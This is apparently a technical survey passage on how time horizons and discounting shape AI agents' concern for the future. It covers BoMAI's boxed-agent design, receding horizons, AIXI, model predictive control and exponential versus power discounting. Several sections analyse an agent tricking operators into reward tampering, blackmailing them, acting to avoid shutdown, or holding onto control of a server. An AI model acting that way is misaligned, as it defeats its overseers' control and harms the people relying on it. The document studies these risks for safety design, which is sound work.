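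Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of BoMAI calling on its mentor falls to zero over time, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that BoMAI's models include the true description of the world and that the policies it considers include the mentor's. Satisfying this assumption takes so many models and policies that no real computer could run BoMAI, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". They offer it as a design whose safety features might carry over to practical systems if someone finds a practical way to approximate general intelligence.

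### What the unambitiousness theorem proves

BoMAI could predict rewards accurately and still be ambitious. If the computer has always stored exactly the reward that the operator typed, two world-models will have predicted every reward correctly so far: one in which the reward is what the operator typed, and one in which it is what the memory contains. But an agent that plans with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee that the agent will behave well.

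The proposed solution is to make the dangerous models less probable from the start. It splits each world-model's computation into two phases. During an episode, the model can make predictions but has limited memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot make predictions. A model that treats the reward as depending only on events in the room can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. A model in which the reward depends on what the operator will do outside must simulate those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

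The agent multiplies its initial probability for a model by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra unit of memory the model uses during an episode. With β = 0.1, three extra units make a model a thousand times less probable. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

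The proof combines two results with an assumption. First, the model the agent uses eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about what happens under the agent's actual policy. Second, if β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model, so a model that meets the first two conditions must be benign.

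A strong penalty on memory also makes the true model less probable, because that model needs memory too. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's use of its mentor that is inversely proportional to the true model's initial probability. A smaller β penalizes memory more strongly and lowers that probability. This raises the limit, so the agent may depend on its mentor for longer.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. The widths ranged from 8 units for a task with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the networks for a walking task and its harder version, both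 with 24 variables, had widths of 400 and 1,600 units, so width did not depend only on the size of the environment. These networks also had to act well, which is different from predicting rewards. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data. They present the exercise only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

The theorem also sets no date by which the agent becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger is small in the meantime. A few episodes would teach the agent that rewards stop when the door opens, and the mentor could easily reinforce this lesson. Planning a takeover would require detailed knowledge of a world the agent never observes directly, which should take much longer to acquire. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum post about the design, Cohen suspects that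 the agent is unambitious for its entire lifetime, but explains that the title says "asymptotically" because the proof establishes only that.

### Harm within a single episode

Dividing an agent's work into episodes may not make it safe, because a capable agent may not need much time to do harm. A system that can break into computers could do a great deal of damage in an hour, and perhaps in a few seconds, if damage would raise its reward before the episode ended. Shortening the episode further relies on a guess about how fast the agent can work, and it rules out most useful tasks.

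BoMAI restricts what the agent can reach before the episode ends, so the agent's speed matters much less. A day-long episode in a sealed room could therefore be safer than a ten-second one on the internet. The protection depends on how well the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this a smaller occupational risk than a coal miner's, and think a large company could afford the installation.

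Cohen and colleagues claim that such a room would limit how much information could get out during an episode, given three assumptions about physics. The first is that information travels only by vibrations in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. The second is that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with body and clothes alone, and the third is that the operator cannot control any emission of particles that pass through glass. The weakest point is the solid support that holds up the inner box, because vibrations can travel through it. They suggest cancelling the vibrations and masking the rest with noise, but do not solve the engineering problem.

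Even a perfectly isolated room does not control what the operator remembers after leaving. BoMAI is as indifferent to the outside world as any episodic agent is to its next episode, so it has no incentive to make its advice safe to follow. It does have an incentive to make the advice convincing, because the operator sets the reward before anyone can try the advice. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a dangerous failure, because people can discover the mistake and adjust the procedure. That seems right if the advice is a research proposal that merely fails, but less so if it does serious harm the first time someone acts on it.

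They suggest using a later episode as a check, in which the operators ask BoMAI for the best argument that its proposal will fail. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, so it gains nothing by defending its earlier proposal and can earn its reward by finding fault with it. They also describe a version in which two agents debate in front of the operator and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. Each agent then has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and neither gains by sending the operator out of the room.

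Blackmail worries Cohen and colleagues more. BoMAI might demand a high reward and threaten that something terrible will happen outside the room if the operator refuses. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it does not care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. They add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to the agent. The first reply works if the operator knows what to avoid, but Cohen and colleagues also allow that an operator might act for the agent unknowingly. To defeat the threat, such an operator would have to avoid acting on anything learned in the room, including the answer they went in to get.

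## Receding horizons

A fixed deadline and a schedule of episodes both require someone to decide when the agent's concern ends. A receding horizon needs no such date, because at every step the agent counts the rewards of the next H steps. But this means the agent counts different rewards at different steps, and in the rising-payment problem it ends up with nothing as a result.

### Waiting forever

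With H = 2, the agent counts only the present step and the next one. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it plans to wait and then take the 2/3. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. At every step k, it can have k/(k + 1) now or (k + 1)/(k + 2) one step later. The later reward is always larger, so a naive agent always waits and never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter use this case to show how badly an agent with inconsistent weights can do.

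The agent calculates correctly at every step, but its plan fails because a reward just outside today's window is inside tomorrow's. At step 1, the agent gives no weight to the reward of 3/4 at step 3, so the best reward it counts is 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it gives the 3/4 full weight, so the 2/3 is no longer the best.

A longer window makes things slightly worse. With H = 100, the agent plans at step 1 to take 100/101 at step 100, and at step 2 it plans to take 101/102 at step 101. It still never collects anything, and its first self has now lost 100/101 instead of 2/3. Of all the receding horizons, only H = 1 avoids the trap, because that agent counts no later payment and takes the 1/2 at once. (A sophisticated agent with H = 2 would foresee the next delay and take a payment at step 1 or step 2.)

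The trap also depends on there being no penalty for waiting. Suppose each wait reduced the agent's total by 0.1. At step 1, waiting would be worth 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.57, which is more than 1/2, so the agent would wait. At step 2, waiting would be worth 3/4 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is less than 2/3, so it would take the payment, just as it had planned. Much of the practical success of receding horizons comes from tasks like this one, in which the penalty for delay falls within the agent's window.

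### The choice of horizon for AIXI

An agent with no limit on how far ahead it counts rewards also never stops waiting. Hutter faced both problems when he designed AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that learns to act in any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some last step. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter describes the choice of this last step as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

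If we knew the agent's lifetime, we could count every reward up to its end. We usually don't know it, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how well it performs. Exponential discounting removes the final date but introduces another arbitrary number, the time scale 1/(1 − γ). A horizon proportional to the agent's age avoids fixing any time scale in advance. Hutter thinks such a horizon might be enough for all practical needs, but is uncomfortable with building this limit into a theory of general intelligence.

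He gives two ways to make the horizon grow with age, power discounting and a window whose length is a fixed multiple of the agent's age, and treats them as qualitatively the same. But by the general criterion for consistency, power discounting is consistent and the growing window is not, because it is still a moving window. In the rising-payment problem, an agent whose window covers 2k steps at step k plans at step 1 to stop at step 2, at step 2 to stop at step 5, and at step 5 to stop at step 14, and it keeps postponing in this way, so it never collects anything either.

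Hutter favors weighting step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs k. These weights depend only on k, so the agent is consistent. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

He also tries to remove the limit by asking what AIXI would do as the last step moves off to infinity, but finds that "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, an agent that works for k days in a row can then take k² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first, so an agent with no last day works forever and gets no reward.

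Hutter is unsure whether the choice of horizon hardly matters, as long as the horizon is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps, or whether it will turn out to be a central problem for any AI system that plans. He conjectures, but has not proved, that an infinite horizon gives correct behavior in environments whose distant past and future are only loosely connected, a condition that excludes the holiday example.

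*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) supports long horizons by arguing that most problems of balancing exploration against exploitation disappear if the horizon is large enough or the agent's initial assumptions are general enough. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has little reason to spend any of them learning. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can approximate AIXI itself, but that a program can approximate an agent whose expected reward is within a chosen ε of the best, even with an infinite horizon. This result is about computability and doesn't settle which horizon an agent should have.

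### How much a cut-off can cost

A fixed lookahead often does little harm, partly because the agent's discount weights may be nearly consistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem bounds the loss in such cases.

The theorem measures how much the agent's weights change from one step to the next. For each step k, let Δ(k) be the sum, over all dates from step k + 1 onwards, of the absolute difference between the weight that the self at step k gives to that date and the weight that the next self gives to it. Let t be the first step from which no policy can bring the first self more than ε in expected value, by its own weights. The regret of the first self is then at most

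ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(t − 1).

In the proof, the selves take over control one at a time. The second self's plan is at least as good as the first's by the second self's weights, so it can be worse by the first self's weights only because the two sets of weights differ. Since every reward is between 0 and 1, this difference can add at most Δ(1) to the regret. The same reasoning applies to each later handover, and the first self can lose at most ε after step t. Small rounding errors in a consistent agent's weights can therefore do only a little harm.

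For a plain receding horizon, however, the theorem guarantees nothing. Each time the window moves, one new date goes from a weight of 0 to a weight of 1, so every Δ(k) is 1. The first self counts H steps, so the bound is H, the most it could ever have collected.

A better proof cannot improve the bound in general, because Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret almost reaches it. Each self gives no weight to the present reward and full weight to almost every later reward before step t. At any step the agent can leave for a steady income, which is very slightly higher the later it leaves. Every self prefers to leave one step later, because it gives no weight to the present reward it loses by waiting. With t = 12, the first self expects a total of nearly 10 and gets nothing, while the bound is just over 10.

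The theorem is more useful when the agent discounts exponentially but can compute only N steps ahead. The weight of date t is then γ^t inside the window and zero outside it. When the window moves on from step k, the only change is that the weight of date k + N rises from zero to γ^(k+N), so Δ(k) = γ^(k+N). The first window covers steps 1 to N, so the first self can lose nothing from step N + 1 onward. With ε = 0, the bound is therefore the sum of γ^i for i from N + 1 to 2N.

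Lattimore and Hutter print this sum with limits of N and 2N − 2, which do not follow from their definitions. They treat the first self as having nothing to lose from step N onward, although its window still includes that step. The slip makes little difference. For γ = 0.9 and N = 10, the sum is 2.14 with the printed limits and 2.04 with the corrected ones.

These bounds use the first self's cut-off weights. A designer who cuts off the lookahead only to save computing time will want to know the loss by the full weights, which can be bounded by a short argument that Lattimore and Hutter do not give. Whenever the window moves, the agent could keep its old plan and add the reward from the new step, which is at least zero. The total it is on course to collect, by the full weights, therefore never falls. Rewards in the distant future have almost no weight, so the agent cannot keep postponing a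 large part of this total forever, and it ends up with at least as much as its first plan would have yielded. That plan was the best possible for the first N steps, so the loss is at most the weight of all later steps, γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, where the full weights add up to 9, the figures are:

| Lookahead N | Bound on the first self's regret, by its cut-off weights | Most the first self could collect, by those weights | Bound on the loss, by the full weights |
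|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.86 | 3.14 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 7.91 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 8.95 | 0.046 |

An agent that looks 10 steps ahead could thus lose up to a third of the largest possible total, and one that looks 50 steps ahead up to about half a percent. The actual loss may be much smaller. In the rising-payment problem with γ = 0.9, taking the payment at steps 1 to 4 is worth 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, so an agent with unlimited lookahead takes 3/4 at step 3. An agent that sees only two steps ahead also waits at steps 1 and 2 and takes the payment at step 3, so it loses nothing by the full weights. But the cut-off weights it used at step 1 counted only steps 1 and 2, so by those weights the payment at step 3 is worth nothing.

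### Model predictive control

Engineers build controllers that replan over a moving window, a method called model predictive control or receding horizon control. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates its first success to chemical plants in the 1970s and calls it one of the most popular modern control methods in industry. The controller starts from the system's current state and computes the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next N steps. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and computes a new sequence. The usual aim is to bring a system to a chosen operating point, such as a set temperature, and keep it there.

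*Abstraction-based branch and bound approach to Q-learning for hybrid optimal control* (2020) points out that a window that is too short can stop the controller from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a badly adjusted machine wastes 1 unit of energy per step. Adjusting it takes one step and uses 5 units, after which the machine wastes nothing. Over a three-step window, leaving the machine alone wastes 3 units and adjusting it uses 5, so the controller leaves it alone, and does the same at every later step. It never plans to adjust the machine, whereas the agent in the payment problem keeps planning to act and then putting it off.

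Here a longer window solves the problem. With six steps, leaving the machine alone costs 6 and adjusting it at once costs 5, so the controller adjusts it. Unlike in the payment problem, every step of delay has a cost, and these costs add up within the window until they exceed the cost of acting.

Grüne gives a general version of this result. He assumes that every step away from the target has a cost, and that the lowest total cost over any window is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest cost of a single step. A long enough window then brings the system to its target. The total cost over all time is at most the best possible cost divided by a number α, which approaches 1 as the window grows. If α is 0.8, for example, the controller's total cost is at most 25% higher than that of an ideal controller with an infinite horizon. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems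 on Graphs* (2026) derives a minimum window length of this kind for one class of systems.

The more usual method is to keep the window short and add a penalty, called a terminal cost, for the state in which the plan leaves the system. Suppose the controller with the three-step window also had a penalty of 5 units if the machine was still badly adjusted at the end of the window, since someone would have to adjust it eventually. The total for leaving it alone would then be 3 + 5 = 8, and the controller would adjust it at once.

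Grüne sets out the standard stability result for this method, which he traces to a survey by Mayne and colleagues from 2000. The designer chooses a terminal set, which is a region around the target where every plan must end, and a terminal cost F for each state in it. From every state in the set, there must be an action that keeps the system in the set and lowers F by at least the cost of that step:

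F(next state) − F(present state) ≤ −(cost of the step).

If this holds and the costs meet some mild technical conditions, the controller brings the system to its target whenever the system can reach the terminal set from its starting state within N steps.

To see why, suppose the controller has just carried out the first step of its plan. It could follow the rest of the plan and then add one more step inside the terminal set, where F would fall by at least the cost of that step. The lowest total cost from the new state is therefore below the previous total by at least the cost of the step just taken. Since the total cannot fall below zero, the cost of each step must shrink towards zero, and only the target has a cost of zero. A quantity that keeps falling in this way is a Lyapunov function, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

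For linear systems with quadratic costs, engineers can find a suitable F by solving the standard Riccati equation. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) does this with one MATLAB command. *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) shows that well-chosen terminal costs also stabilize a class of nonlinear problems. However, according to *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, a terminal set usually reduces the range of starting states that the controller can handle, and a terminal cost makes it much harder to estimate how far the controller falls short of the best possible one.

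### Consistency at the price of the limit

A stable controller can still change its plans on the way to the target. The changes stop if the terminal cost is exact, meaning it equals the lowest possible cost of everything after the window. Minimizing the cost of the next N steps plus the terminal cost then minimizes the total cost, so the controller's short plan is the beginning of the best full plan. If the weights behind the full plan are consistent, that plan remains optimal as the controller carries it out. *Toward infinite-horizon optimality in nonlinear model predictive control* (Hu and Linnemann, 2002) proves that its controller does as well as one with an infinite horizon if the terminal cost is exact in a region around the target.

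The same method stops the agent from waiting forever. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead, assigns no value to payments after step 10, and adds the value of reaching the end of its window with the payment still unclaimed. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now, 2/3 at step 2, and 10/11 for waiting beyond the window. It waits, and from then on it behaves exactly like an agent with a fixed deadline at step 10, although it never searches more than two steps ahead.

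The agent now keeps to its plan because it cares about step 10 from the start. Suppose someone plans to withdraw the offer after step 4, and the agent can pay to prevent this. At step 1, the plain agent with H = 2 would pay nothing, since the change would not affect steps 1 and 2. The agent with the added value would pay up to 0.109, because it stands to lose 10/11 − 4/5. If a designer chose a two-step window so that the agent would have no reason to interfere with later events, the added value removes that protection, even though the agent still searches only two steps ahead.

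The standard stability condition has the same effect. It requires F to be non-negative and to fall at every step by at least the cost of that step, so F must be at least as large as the sum of all remaining costs. Adding such a term to stabilize a controller therefore makes it take the whole future into account. The one exception is a terminal set that contains only the target, where F can be zero. But the controller must then plan to reach the target within every window, and no further costs arise once it is there.

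The added value is common in game-playing programs. Hutter notes that chess programs which search a fixed number of moves ahead also assign a heuristic reward to the position at the end of the search. This reward reflects the prospect of winning, perhaps forty moves later, so the search depth limits how far ahead the program calculates but not how far ahead it aims.

### A short window as an approximation or as the whole concern

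A designer who wants the agent to serve a long-term goal might still use a short window because the computer is too slow to search further. That designer should judge the agent by the full weights, and will see a longer window or an accurate terminal value as an improvement. Another designer might use the same window to keep the agent from having a long-term goal, in which case either change would bring back the concern for the future that the window was meant to exclude.

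Behavior alone may not reveal whether an agent's lookahead window is an approximation or the whole of its concern. The exponential discounter with a two-step lookahead takes the payment at step 3 in both cases. If the window is an approximation, the agent has done as well as possible, but if it cares about nothing beyond the window, it has lost everything it wanted at the start. We therefore have to know which weights express its aims before we can say whether it failed.

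When the window is an approximation, a mismatch with the user's aims can also change how much risk the agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have a limited budget and may not survive to the end of their task. With a short horizon, such an agent can prefer a risky action that it would avoid with a longer one. In one example, the agent stops choosing the risky action when its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. A user who cares about the longer period could therefore get a more reckless agent merely because its planning horizon was too short.

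An agent that cares only about what happens within its window can still make the same short-term choice repeatedly. The controller with the six-step window adjusts the machine each time it slips, for as long as the controller runs. Similarly, an agent that earns slightly more in every window by keeping control of a server may keep it for years, although it never plans more than H steps ahead. If H is 2 or more, the agent's present self may also gain from fixing its later choices in advance. In the payment problem, for example, the first self would gain 2/3 by making sure that the agent stops at step 2.

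## Exponential and power discounting

A receding horizon upsets an agent's plans because a reward just outside the window goes from no weight to full weight in a single step. Under exponential discounting, future rewards also gain weight as they come closer, but all in the same proportion.

### Why a constant factor keeps the agent to its plan

At step k, rewards at steps t₁ and t₂ have weights γ^(t₁−k) and γ^(t₂−k). The ratio of the second weight to the first is γ^(t₂−t₁), which does not depend on k, so the relative weight of the two rewards is the same whenever the agent compares them.

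The table shows this for the rising payment with γ = 0.9. Each row gives the value of taking the payment at each step, counting delays from the step when the agent decides.

| Deciding at | Take 1/2 at step 1 | Take 2/3 at step 2 | Take 3/4 at step 3 | Take 4/5 at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Step 2 | – | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.648 |
| Step 3 | – | – | 0.750 | 0.720 |

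Each row is the row above it divided by 0.9, so the largest value stays in the same column. At step 1 the agent plans to take 3/4 at step 3, and it follows that plan.

At step t, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if γ × (t + 1)/(t + 2) is more than t/(t + 1), which means γ must be more than 1 − 1/(t + 1)². This threshold rises towards 1, so it eventually exceeds any γ below 1. With γ = 0.999, the agent waits until step 31 and takes 31/32. An exponential discounter therefore always takes a payment eventually, while the naive agent with a two-step window never does. Lattimore and Hutter use this contrast to show the value of consistency.

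### A constant chance of ending

Exponential weights also describe an agent that values a reward equally whenever it arrives but may not survive to collect it. Suppose the episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The agent then receives a reward n steps away with probability γⁿ, so the reward's expected value is γⁿ times its size, as if the agent had discounted it. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret γ this way, as the chance that an episode continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect about 100 steps.

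This reading explains why the agent's plans are stable. After surviving 50 steps, the agent can still expect about 100 more, because the chance of ending is the same as before and the agent has learned nothing about it. (An agent that is unsure of the chance does learn something by surviving, and its weights are then no longer exponential.)

The two descriptions lead to the same choices only if the agent can't affect the chance of ending. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and faces a real 1% chance of shutdown after each step. Giving up ten steps of reward to halve that chance would raise its expected total from 100 to about 181, so it has a strong reason to do it. An agent with γ = 0.99 in its weights and no real risk of shutdown has nothing similar to gain, because its weights fall at the same rate whatever it does. A designer who wants γ to limit the agent's concern should therefore build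 it into the weights rather than rely on a real risk of shutdown.

An agent counts the risk of shutdown twice if both its discount weights and its predictions account for it. With γ = 0.99 and a predicted 1% chance of shutdown at each step, a reward n steps away counts for 0.9801ⁿ, and the total weight falls from 100 to about 50. Lattimore and Hutter mention an argument by Shane Legg and Hutter that explicit discounting is unnecessary, since a description of the environment can already include the risks of delay. They add that explicit weights let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

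### How firm a limit γ sets

With γ = 0.99, an exponential discounter places 37% of its weight beyond the first 100 steps, so the common summary of its horizon as 1/(1 − γ) steps, here 100, makes the limit sound sharper than it is. By the formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, covering all but 1% of the weight takes 459 steps, and all but 0.01% takes 917.

The share of the agent's total weight that lies more than N steps ahead is γ^N. For γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, that is about 0.000043. The total weight is 100, so the agent would give up at most 0.0043 now to secure the largest possible reward at every step from that point on.

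But the agent would give up a reward of 0.001 now for a preparation that raises the reward at every step beyond the thousandth from 0 to 1, whereas an agent with an earlier deadline would not. Some of the preparations that worry designers, such as saving a copy of a file, may require a program to give up almost no reward. Still, the weights fall so fast that reducing the sacrifice extends the agent's reach only slowly. If the sacrifice is a thousand times smaller, the preparation remains worthwhile for benefits that start up to 687 steps later.

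All these figures assume that no reward is larger than 1. Without a cap, a single reward of 25,000 in a thousand steps is worth more to this agent than a reward of 1 now. If the reward on offer grew by 2% per step without limit, each step of waiting would multiply its present value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. The agent would wait forever, even though its weights are consistent. A designer who relies on γ to limit an agent's concern for the future must therefore also limit the size of the agent's rewards.

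### Steps and clock time

γ sets the horizon in steps, and a step can last any length of time. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish between algorithmic time, which counts steps, and physical time. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is 10 seconds for a robot that acts ten times per second but 2 seconds for one that acts fifty times per second. Speeding up the controller without changing γ therefore makes the robot more short-sighted. Conversely, if an agent's typical action changes from a one-minute task to a one-day task, the same γ extends its horizon from 100 minutes to 100 days.

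Adjusting γ to the length of the step fixes this. If each step becomes a fifth as long, the new factor should be 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. The horizon is then about 500 steps, which again cover 10 seconds. Tallec and colleagues also multiply each reward by the length of the step, so that an agent with shorter steps does not collect more reward per second just because it takes more of them. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses the same rule in the form γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of the step and λ is the discount rate per unit of time.

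Engineers can also choose γ based on the clock time they want the agent to consider. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which trains controllers for rotating detonation engines, sets γ = 1 − Δt/T for a step of length Δt and a horizon of length T. In one set-up, a step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9.

Keeping the horizon constant in clock time makes learning harder when steps are short. Each action then hardly changes the total reward, and the agent has to work out which of many actions mattered. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences in value between actions shrink in proportion to the length of the step. In their experiments, standard methods that learn the value of each action performed badly with short steps even when γ was adjusted correctly.

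When steps vary in length, an agent can discount either by elapsed time or once per decision, however long the decision lasts. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) compares the two. Suppose two routes lead to the same reward 60 seconds from now, one through six further decisions and the other through two. Discounting by elapsed time gives the reward the same weight on both routes. Discounting per decision with γ = 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.53 on the first route and 0.81 on the second. Under per-decision discounting, an agent that can choose long-running actions can therefore give the same weight to rewards further away in time, without any change in γ.

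### Power discounting and growing horizons

Power discounting is just as consistent, but its effective horizon grows without limit. With β = 2, the weights from step t onwards add up to about 1/t. The weights from step 2t onwards add up to about half that, so the half-weight horizon at age t is about t steps. For other values of β, Hutter gives a formula equivalent to (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) × t, which is 3t for β = 1.5 and about 0.4t for β = 3.

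The difference from exponential discounting shows in the share of the remaining weight that lies more than 1,000 steps ahead:

| Agent's age | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Power, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.00004 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 0.00004 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

Consistency does not by itself limit an agent's concern for the future. It guarantees that the agent's selves at different times agree, but they may still care mostly about rewards a million steps away. A power discounter looks further ahead as it ages, and for any given distance, it will eventually give most of its weight to rewards at least that far away.

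So a power discounter waits longer for a rising payment as it ages. With β = 2, it takes the first payment, 1/2, if the series starts at step 1, waits for the seventh, 7/8, if the series starts at step 100, and waits for the seventieth, 70/71, if the series starts at step 10,000. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 takes the third payment in every case. Anyone who tests a young power discounter will therefore underestimate how far ahead it will later plan, even though it never departs from its original policy.

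Hutter illustrates this with a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, with each run one step longer than the last. The long-run average reward is 1/2. An exponential discounter's valuation of its future keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become longer than its horizon. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), which are close to power weights with β = 2, the valuation settles at the long-run average as the agent ages, because its horizon covers more and more runs.

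A growing horizon is useful for learning. Suppose an agent can choose among several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Testing another machine sacrifices some reward now but may reveal a better machine to use from then on. With γ = 0.99, all later steps together weigh 99 times as much as the present one, so a test that sacrifices 1 unit of reward is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is more than about 0.01 per step. The agent may therefore stop testing and keep using a worse machine forever. With β = 2, later steps together weigh about t times as much as the present one, so any test with a lasting expected benefit eventually becomes worthwhile. Lattimore and Hutter cite this as a reason to let an agent become more far-sighted over time.

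The same arithmetic applies to any sacrifice that brings a lasting benefit, including one made to acquire resources or control. For an extra reward of 0.001 per step, starting next step, the exponential discounter would never give up more than 0.099 now. The power discounter would give up about 0.1 at age 100 and a full step's reward at age 1,000.

Some learning guarantees, however, depend on a bounded horizon. Kim and Lee prove that their agent eventually acts almost optimally under exponential discounting, and extend the proof to date-based weights that fall by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Power weights do not meet this condition, because the ratio between successive weights approaches 1.

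### An experiment with power discounting

Lamont and colleagues tested power discounting on the toy problem in which an agent can take a reward of 4 at any step or reach a reward of 1,000 on the sixth step of a longer path. They set β to 1.01 and ran the agent for 200 steps. For about the first 100 steps, it took the small reward every time. It then began to collect the large reward, returning to the small one for a few steps in between, and these returns became shorter and shorter. Towards the end it pursued only the large reward. Its total reward was 15,412, compared with 33,000 for an agent that is far-sighted throughout.

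Lamont and colleagues compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier and found no inconsistencies. They conclude that the run shows the effect of a growing horizon.

The weights alone cannot explain the agent's behavior in the first 100 steps, though. With β = 1.01, a reward at step 6 has a weight of 0.164, so at step 1 the large reward is worth about 164, while taking the small reward at each of the first six steps is worth about 10. An agent that calculated exactly would have pursued the large reward from the start. Hutter's formula gives it a half-weight horizon of around 10³⁰ steps even at step 1.

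The planning method is a more likely cause. The agent estimated values by sampling possible futures up to seven steps ahead, with a bonus for actions it had rarely sampled. Power weights shrink as the agent ages, which makes the bonus larger relative to the discounted rewards. A search at step 100 may therefore try the long path more often than a search at step 1. Lamont and colleagues note that a large bonus would outweigh the shrinking rewards, and they reduced it for this reason. They did not test whether the bonus caused the change at around step 100.

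The effect they describe does occur with a steeper discount function. An exact planner with β = 5 would take the small reward at each of the first three steps, set out for the large one at step 4, and pursue only large rewards from then on. It would have planned all of this at step 1.

### Comparison with a hard deadline

The worn machine from the discussion of fixed deadlines shows how differently these agents behave as they age. It earns 0.5 per step, and spending one step on repairs raises this to 0.6. Putting off the repair by one step gains 0.5 now and loses 0.6 at the next step. An agent without a deadline therefore repairs the machine as soon as the next step has more than 5/6 of the present step's weight.

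| | Deadline at step 100 | Exponential | Power, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on distant rewards | Zero after step 100 | A share of γ^N beyond N steps, at every age | A share of about t/(t + N) beyond N steps at age t |
| Needs to know the current step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repairs a worn machine | Before step 95 only | At every age if γ is above 5/6, otherwise never | From step 11 onwards |

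Only the deadline removes all concern for later rewards, and the agent needs a clock to apply it. A consistent agent whose weights depend only on delay must discount exponentially. None of its weights can then be zero unless γ is zero, in which case it counts only the present step. A designer who wants an agent to count several steps and nothing after them, without conflict between its earlier and later selves, must tie the cut-off to something other than delay, such as a date or the end of an episode.

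An exponential discounter needs no clock because its best action in a given situation is the same at step 50 and at step 5,000. There is therefore no clock for anyone to tamper with. Setting back the clock of an agent with a deadline would make it count rewards after the date its designer chose, and setting back a power discounter's clock would make it short-sighted again.

Because an exponential discounter expects no last step, it also doesn't neglect its machines or break its promises near the end of its run. If its operators secretly plan to switch it off after step 100, it will still repair a worn machine at step 97, even though the repair will lose more reward than it gains before the shutdown. Future reward influences the agent as strongly late in its life as early on. But this also means the operators can't wait for it to lose interest in the future. An agent that earns 1 per step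 with γ = 0.99 loses a discounted total of 100 if someone switches it off, whether at step 1 or step 5,000.

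## Hyperbolic discounting and mixtures of discount rates

Under hyperbolic discounting, unlike exponential discounting, a reward's weight grows proportionally faster the closer the reward is. An agent that prefers a larger, later reward when both are far off can therefore switch to a smaller, earlier one shortly before the smaller one arrives. Economists call this switch a preference reversal.

### A reversal between Monday and Tuesday

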